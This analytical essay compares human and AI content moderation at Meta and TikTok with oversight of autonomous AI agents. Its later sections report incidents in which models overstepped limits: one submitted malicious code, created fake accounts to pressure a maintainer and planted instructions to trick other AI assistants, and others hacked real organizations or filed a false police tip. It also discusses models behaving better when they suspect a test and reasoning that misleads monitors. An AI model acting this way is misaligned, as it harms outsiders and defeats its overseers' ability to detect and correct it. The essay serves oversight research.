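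Meta's claim of better average accuracy is plausible on the evidence so far. Its published precision for Instagram has risen since late 2025, though Facebook's has barely changed. The employees are more convincing about redress and particular languages, which Meta's averages don't cover. A handful of anonymous accounts isn't enough to support the phrase "severely broken".

Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing how it ran the tests. The most important detail is which reviewers the AI was compared with, because outperforming a contractor who has 36 seconds per post is much easier than outperforming a specialist who knows the country. Readers would also need to know how Meta chose the posts, who decided the correct answers, and whether the models had already been given similar posts labeled with those reviewers' decisions. Results by language and by type of penalty would show whether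 some groups of users are worse off even if the average improves.

Meta could test the change better during the rollout than by comparing one year with the next. It is switching policy areas in phases, so for a few weeks in each area it could send a random half of the queue to people and the other half to the AI. Specialists could then do a blind audit of a sample from both halves. Changes in the news or in users' behavior would affect both halves equally, which was not true of YouTube's two quarters in 2020.

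### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has made a similar argument for automation, with less public evidence. In August 2025 it announced plans that put more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London at risk. A committee of MPs asked how it would protect users. Ali Law, TikTok's policy director for northern Europe, replied in a letter that AI, outside contractors and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee complained that he had not supplied the data or risk assessment behind this claim.

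TikTok replied that, of the rule-breaking content it removed, it took down over 99% before anyone reported it and over 90% before anyone viewed it. Like Facebook's proactive rate, these figures exclude content the platform missed, so citing them doesn't answer the committee.

Law gave MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a fuller defense in March 2026, after the cuts were complete. He said that TikTok tests such changes for speed and effectiveness before making them and had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the UK regulator. Some of the people who lost their jobs had labeled content to train AI or taught other teams to apply the rules, so their departure didn't directly reduce the number of videos that people reviewed. Law also said that automation had cut the amount of particularly graphic material reaching moderators by 76%, which benefits them whatever its effect on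 accuracy.

The same hearing showed how easily people can blame a failure on the cuts. The police had just reported that sex offenders were using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing on livestreams, and the MP Daniel Zeichner said a human being would have spotted this instantly. Someone watching the stream probably would have, but nobody at the hearing established that moderators watched such streams before the cuts.

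TikTok cut more trust and safety jobs in July 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of about 300 job losses in Dublin. TikTok didn't attribute the cuts to AI and said it was concentrating some of its workforce in key locations. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reported that hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain were affected as the platforms invested in AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. When an office closes, then, a contractor in another country may take over reviewing the same videos. The drop of about 40% in TikTok's EU moderators since October 2024 is better evidence of a real reduction.

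Human moderators still matter at TikTok's current level of automation. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the platform removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated technology. The remaining 3% or less could still be more than five million videos in three months. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

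### From deciding posts to testing models

Both companies say people are moving to different work. At Meta, experts write the rules, train and test the models, measure how they perform and decide the most complex cases. Law told MPs that TikTok's remaining specialists focus on nuance and analyzing trends. Deciding individual cases is therefore becoming a smaller part of people's work, and measuring and correcting the system is becoming more important.

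This work takes far fewer people than reviewing every doubtful post. Suppose Meta checked 1,000 random decisions each quarter in each of 50 languages and ten policy areas, with two people labeling each decision. At two minutes a label, the million labels would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 70 full-time reviewers. A company that has cut thousands of moderators could easily afford this. It would, however, have to keep people who know each language well, and those who cover less common languages are easy to lose in a layoff because they have little daily work.

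Human review also produced training data. According to the Financial Times, Meta's language models were trained on past decisions by human reviewers. If people stop deciding ordinary cases, the platform has fewer new human decisions to train on. It then needs someone whose job is to look for changes such as a new code word used by drug dealers.

People who test a model also need the authority to act on what they find. If a tester discovers that 20% of removals in one language are wrong, they need to be able to send those posts back to human reviewers, and the platform needs to still have those reviewers. YouTube could restore human review in September 2020 because it still had the reviewers it had sent home. A platform that has ended its vendor contracts would need months to hire and train replacements.

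### When one model checks another

Platforms with fewer human reviewers have a strong reason to let one AI check another. Meta's use of language models for a second opinion in 2025 was an early example. A second check helps most when the two models make different mistakes, because the second model will approve any error it shares with the first.

Suppose two models judge the same 10,000 posts, and each is wrong about 1,000 of them. The platform carries out every decision they agree on and sends the rest to people, who always decide correctly.

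| | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on which both models are wrong | 100 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Posts on which they disagree | 1,800 | 800 | 0 |
| Posts on which they agree | 8,200 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Error rate where they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% | 10% |

Both models are 90% accurate in every column. If their mistakes are independent, the second model and the human reviewers together catch nine in ten of the first model's mistakes. If the models share 600 mistakes, six times as many get through. A manager might prefer the models with shared mistakes, because they agree on 92% of posts instead of 82%, which leaves reviewers fewer than half as many disputes to settle. Identical models never disagree, so reviewers see no posts and catch no mistakes.

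For two models with the same error rate, the share of posts on which both are wrong is

*e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. In the middle column, *e* is 0.1 and *ρ* is about 0.56.

A slight correlation between two models' mistakes matters more when the mistakes are rare. If each model misjudges 1% of posts and the mistakes are independent, both will misjudge the same 100 posts in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, both will misjudge 1,090, about 11 times as many. A platform that multiplies two small error rates to predict how well its double check works could be far too optimistic.

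Models are likely to share mistakes if they learned from the same decisions, follow the same written rules or are versions of the same underlying model. If Meta's reviewers removed news reports about the Taliban as praise for terrorism, two models trained on those removals may both make the same mistake. People share mistakes too, as the two reviewers of the Indian newspaper's post did, so replacing the second model with a hurried person with the same training may not help much.

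A second check is better when it uses something the first one lacked, such as a model from another developer trained on different examples, or the user's own explanation of the post. A system can be very good at catching one kind of error without being independent of the system it checks. For example, the monitor in Claude Code did well against planted commands, but that doesn't show how often it would repeat the AI agent's own misjudgments.

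Platforms can measure how often models make the same mistake by having specialists check a random sample of the decisions on which the models agree. In the example, 1,000 such decisions would contain about 12 mistakes if the models' errors were independent and about 65 if they were partly shared. Checking only disagreements would not reveal the difference, because the models agree whenever they make the same mistake.

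The same difficulty affects measurement, now that Meta also uses AI tools to estimate prevalence. For example, out of a million views, 1,000 might be of posts that break the rules. An enforcement model prevents 600 of those views, and 300 of the remaining 400 are of a kind of post it doesn't recognize as a violation. If the measuring model also fails to recognize that kind of post, it will count only 100 violating views and report a prevalence of about 0.01%, when the true figure is about 0.04%.

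## Which lessons hold for autonomous AI systems

AI agents act far faster than anyone can check their actions, so they create the same shortage of human attention as content moderation does. The people overseeing them are usually their users, who have other work to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how those users divide their attention. It draws on sessions in Claude Code and on about a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other organizations had built on Anthropic's models.

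### How users supervise agents

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

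That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of close attention. A longer turn gives the user more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, the same rate of interruption per minute would raise the share of interrupted turns from 5% to nearly 10%. Most of the reasons Anthropic lists for interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can redirect an agent often and still miss a dangerous command. The Decoder interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

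In agents built by other organizations, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude produced these estimates, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks that its customers made later. Still, the decline makes sense, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

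Claude also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A moderation classifier similarly sends doubtful posts to human reviewers, but neither system flags the errors it makes with high confidence.

### What monitors pass to people

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used a monitor by default instead of asking the user for approval. Anthropic says the monitor is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to manual approval. About 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block.

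Unlike a moderated post, a blocked agent may revise its action and try again. Suppose an agent kept trying equally dangerous commands, and the monitor had an 89% chance of catching each one, the same as its rate for the planted commands. There would be about a 30% chance that one got through before the third block brought in the user. A monitor's miss rate for a single action therefore understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying, though most blocked agents probably choose something safer.

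Some monitors alert the developer's staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors read records of finished work and pass on the suspicious ones. Typically, one advanced AI agent checks another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

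In outline, this is the moderation pipeline again, but moderation could take several things for granted that don't always hold for agents.

### From separate posts to chains of actions

Platforms mostly decide posts one at a time. One wrong removal rarely causes the next, so an auditor can draw a thousand decisions at random and judge each on its own. An agent's actions build on one another. If each action has a chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

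1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Error rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With an error rate of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 moderation decisions and an agent's task of 1,000 actions each have a 63% chance of including at least one error. A moderation error typically affects one post and leaves the other 999 decisions intact, but an agent that misreads its instructions at step 50 may spend the remaining 950 steps on the wrong thing.

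The calculation can overstate the danger. Agents notice and repair some of their errors, for example when a test of their code fails. If they repaired nine in ten, the chance of an unrepaired error in 1,000 actions would fall to 9.5%. Errors may also cluster. If all of them fell in 1% of tasks, with 100 errors in each, the rate per action would still be 0.1%, but 99% of tasks would be free of errors.

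An auditor can't tell these situations apart by sampling single actions and has to sample whole tasks. Reading 1,000 tasks of 1,000 actions each, at ten seconds an action, would take about 2,800 hours, compared with 33 hours for 1,000 posts at two minutes each. Most tasks are much shorter than that. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, though by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes.

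Individual actions can also look harmless when the task as a whole is harmful. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the usual safeguards were off and internet access was deliberately on, as was standard for these tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

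*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the worst case for UK AISI. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Programmers open accounts and propose code changes every day, so a reviewer who saw only one of these steps might well have approved it.

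Even a model's developer may not see an agent's full sequence of actions. When other organizations build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it had to analyze those tool calls in isolation in its study of agent autonomy.

### Harm that can't be undone

Platforms can remove posts first and hear objections later because they can restore a post. Moderation errors aren't fully reversible, since a restored post has still missed some of its audience and a threat that stayed up has already frightened someone. But an AI agent can delete the only copy of a database or send money to a stranger, and an appeal can't undo either.

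Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of tool calls. If they were spread evenly, a task of 1,000 actions would contain about eight. Reviewing those eight for two minutes each would take a person about a quarter of an hour, while reviewing all 1,000 that carefully would take most of a working week. Sorting actions by reversibility could therefore keep the workload manageable, provided that software can recognize the irreversible ones.

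The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions may not last. Claude classified the calls, the data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Agents that handle payments or medical records may take irreversible actions more often.

The number of actions can matter as much as their type. Stopping one process is routine, but in one case Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of the company's computing system and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

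### Searching 481 million transcripts

A sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to measure ordinary moderation errors, but a sample of that size from an autonomous agent would almost certainly contain none of its worst errors, and even one of those may be unacceptable.

Anthropic had to search its own records for such errors. In July 2026, it reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent for the search to save time, and that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident.

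Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

If there were only four incidents, a random sample would have had to cover more than half of the transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one, so searching everything by machine was the only practical option. The result is reassuring only if the search misses few incidents. Finding the four known incidents again tests this in the same way as planting items would, but four is a small number, and a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like, so an unfamiliar kind might be harder to find. Planting a few hundred invented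 incidents of different kinds would give a much better estimate of how many the search misses.

An error budget is of little use when even one error is unacceptable, because no feasible audit could confirm that the error rate was low enough. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it essential that models being tested be unable to cause harm outside the test, even if they try. Rate limits in content moderation are a modest precedent for this kind of safeguard, since they limit spam whether or not the classifier recognizes it.

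### When nobody complains

Platforms learn about many of their mistakes from users who notice that a post has disappeared and appeal. The user of an AI agent can complain about a bad result, but other people affected by the agent's actions may not know that an agent was involved.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude filled out a form saying it might have information about one of the killings. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

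The false tip was marked as spam and apparently misled nobody. Anthropic discovered it about two months later and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also said the cases involve "real victims, grieving families", as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Without notice from Anthropic, the police had little chance of telling the tip from any other false one.

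More serious actions can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that, of the first three organizations Anthropic found Claude had hacked, two hadn't detected the hack. In the British case, UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's own security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

Agents therefore make far more errors than people complain about. Operators need to keep complete logs and search them for effects on outsiders, whether or not anyone has complained. They also need to notify the people affected, as platforms notify users whose content they remove. An agent could help by identifying itself in every form and message it sends, so that recipients know whom to contact. This would have helped in Philadelphia, but it would do nothing about a model that creates fake accounts, so operators would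 still need logs.

### Experts who follow the agent

For most moderation decisions, someone could judge the post correctly, and the difficulty was getting it to that person. With agents, even a qualified person may add little independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favored, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

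If there were two options and the analysts had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time. A match of 86% would result if 72% of them followed the agent and the rest chose independently. An organization that treats the analyst's decision as a separate check on the agent would therefore be largely mistaken, although the analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow it, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer.

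Moderation auditors decide cases without seeing the first decision, so that it doesn't influence them. An analyst could likewise write down a choice before the agent recommends one. This is practical for a few important decisions, but not for a long technical task in which the agent makes hundreds of choices.

An agent's explanation can also mislead a reviewer. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer it had attacked was a real person, the model often argued that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The argument about the date is easy to reject, but a reviewer who doesn't write software might accept the one about the file.

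### Models that suspect a test

Users change their behavior to avoid enforcement, but a moderation classifier scores a post the same way whether or not an auditor will check the result. Sampling audits and planted test items both rely on this consistency.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's newer models tried this much less often, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The newer models also noted in their reasoning, much more often than Mythos 5 (2% of runs), that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognizing tests.

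These invented numbers illustrate how large the effect could be. Both models misbehave in 10% of tasks when they don't suspect a test and in 1% when they do, and both suspect a test in 1% of their real work.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests in which it suspects a test | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehavior in tests | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Misbehavior in real work | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The newer model looks about three times as safe but behaves no better in use.

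There is some direct evidence that an AI system can behave differently when told it is being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor peralice added one line to the start of a task, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts with the line and 34% without it. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

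Suspicion can also bias a test in the other direction, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may do things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still want evaluators to take such behavior seriously, because Mythos 5 made the same kind of claim about people who were real.

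Overseers need to watch what a model does, because its answers about harm don't reliably show how it will act. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, the model more often answered correctly that an attack would harm someone, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

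Operators should compare test results with records of real work, because models seem to suspect a test less often during real work. OpenAI has reported that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. But real records contain few of the dangerous situations that tests create, so neither source is enough alone.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead its monitor. As Järviniemi and colleagues note, Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that accepts the agent's account repeats the agent's error, just as two similar moderation models can make the same mistake. In December, UK AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

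### Outside review with the developer's evidence

Outside reviewers of AI developers can examine only what the company gives them, as is true of Appeals Centre Europe when it reviews account suspensions. In October 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue ends their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

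METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report alone would therefore have been too optimistic. But Anthropic decided what to share, so METR couldn't rule out that other evidence would have changed its view again.

METR (2026) used its own measurements and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic to review an earlier report on sabotage risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check such a statement, but it tells them whether the reviewer thinks the missing material matters.

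The prospect of an outside review can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed while collecting material for METR. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regular public figures on how well people oversee its agents and promises to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. This would make it harder to leave out unfavorable evidence. But the evaluators would still need the company's permission to be there, much as DSA auditors depend on the platforms that hire them.

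### Should people still approve individual actions?

Anthropic concludes from its autonomy study that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, as long as people can intervene when it matters. Douek reached a similar conclusion about moderation, and both are right about routine decisions. Users who click through permission requests provide little protection. But Douek recommends overseeing whole systems, which works best when decisions are separate, errors are frequent and the system behaves the same under audit as it does otherwise. For agents, this approach can miss the errors that matter most. People can still approve the few irreversible actions, and it would be a mistake to give that up because they can't check the rest.

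The moderation record can also be read as showing that oversight weakens whenever it costs money. TikTok and Meta cut reviewers while their platforms kept growing, and people using agents have the same incentive to reduce oversight. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about a type of command. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Business customers who used the monitor completed about 25% more code changes, so careful approval visibly reduces output.

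But less human review doesn't always mean worse oversight. The monitor that replaced the permission requests caught far more planted dangers than people did. Organizations also tighten control after embarrassing failures. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after discovering actions like the Philadelphia tip, and UK AISI no longer enables it by default. Meta sped up its cross-check reviews after press reports and criticism from the Oversight Board. Failures can therefore offset some of the pressure to cut costs, but only if someone discovers them, which is much less certain with agents.

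The failures of content moderation are more relevant to autonomous agents than its remedies are. A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row is in much the same position as a moderator late in a shift, and an outside auditor needs evidence from the company in either field. The statistics of sampling also apply to both, since they don't depend on what the sample contains. The remedies are harder to copy because agents differ from posts. Appeals lose much of their value when victims don't know what happened, as do random samples of single decisions when harm develops over hundreds of steps.

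Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar at Microsoft Research, questions whether oversight must keep up with whatever volume companies produce. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), he argued that platforms treat their size as a reason why automation is inevitable, although they chose to grow that large. If a platform is too large to moderate well, that may be a reason to limit its size. Naito's proposal to cap what enters review follows a similar logic.

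This is hard to apply to social media, which already has billions of users. It may be easier with agents, because an operator can limit what they do without limiting how many people use them. An agent can write code all night in a closed environment and wait until morning for permission to send anything out. A company could also cap the number of irreversible actions per day at what its staff can properly check. If two reviewers each have six hours a day and need two minutes per action, the cap would be 360. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, that cap would still allow about 45,000 actions of all kinds per day.

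Making agents wait would slow work that needs quick contact with the outside world, such as customer service, even though most of the delayed actions would have been harmless. Competition is a bigger obstacle, because a company that makes its agents wait may lose business to one that doesn't. A voluntary limit is therefore most likely to last where a single mistake would cost the company more than the delay.
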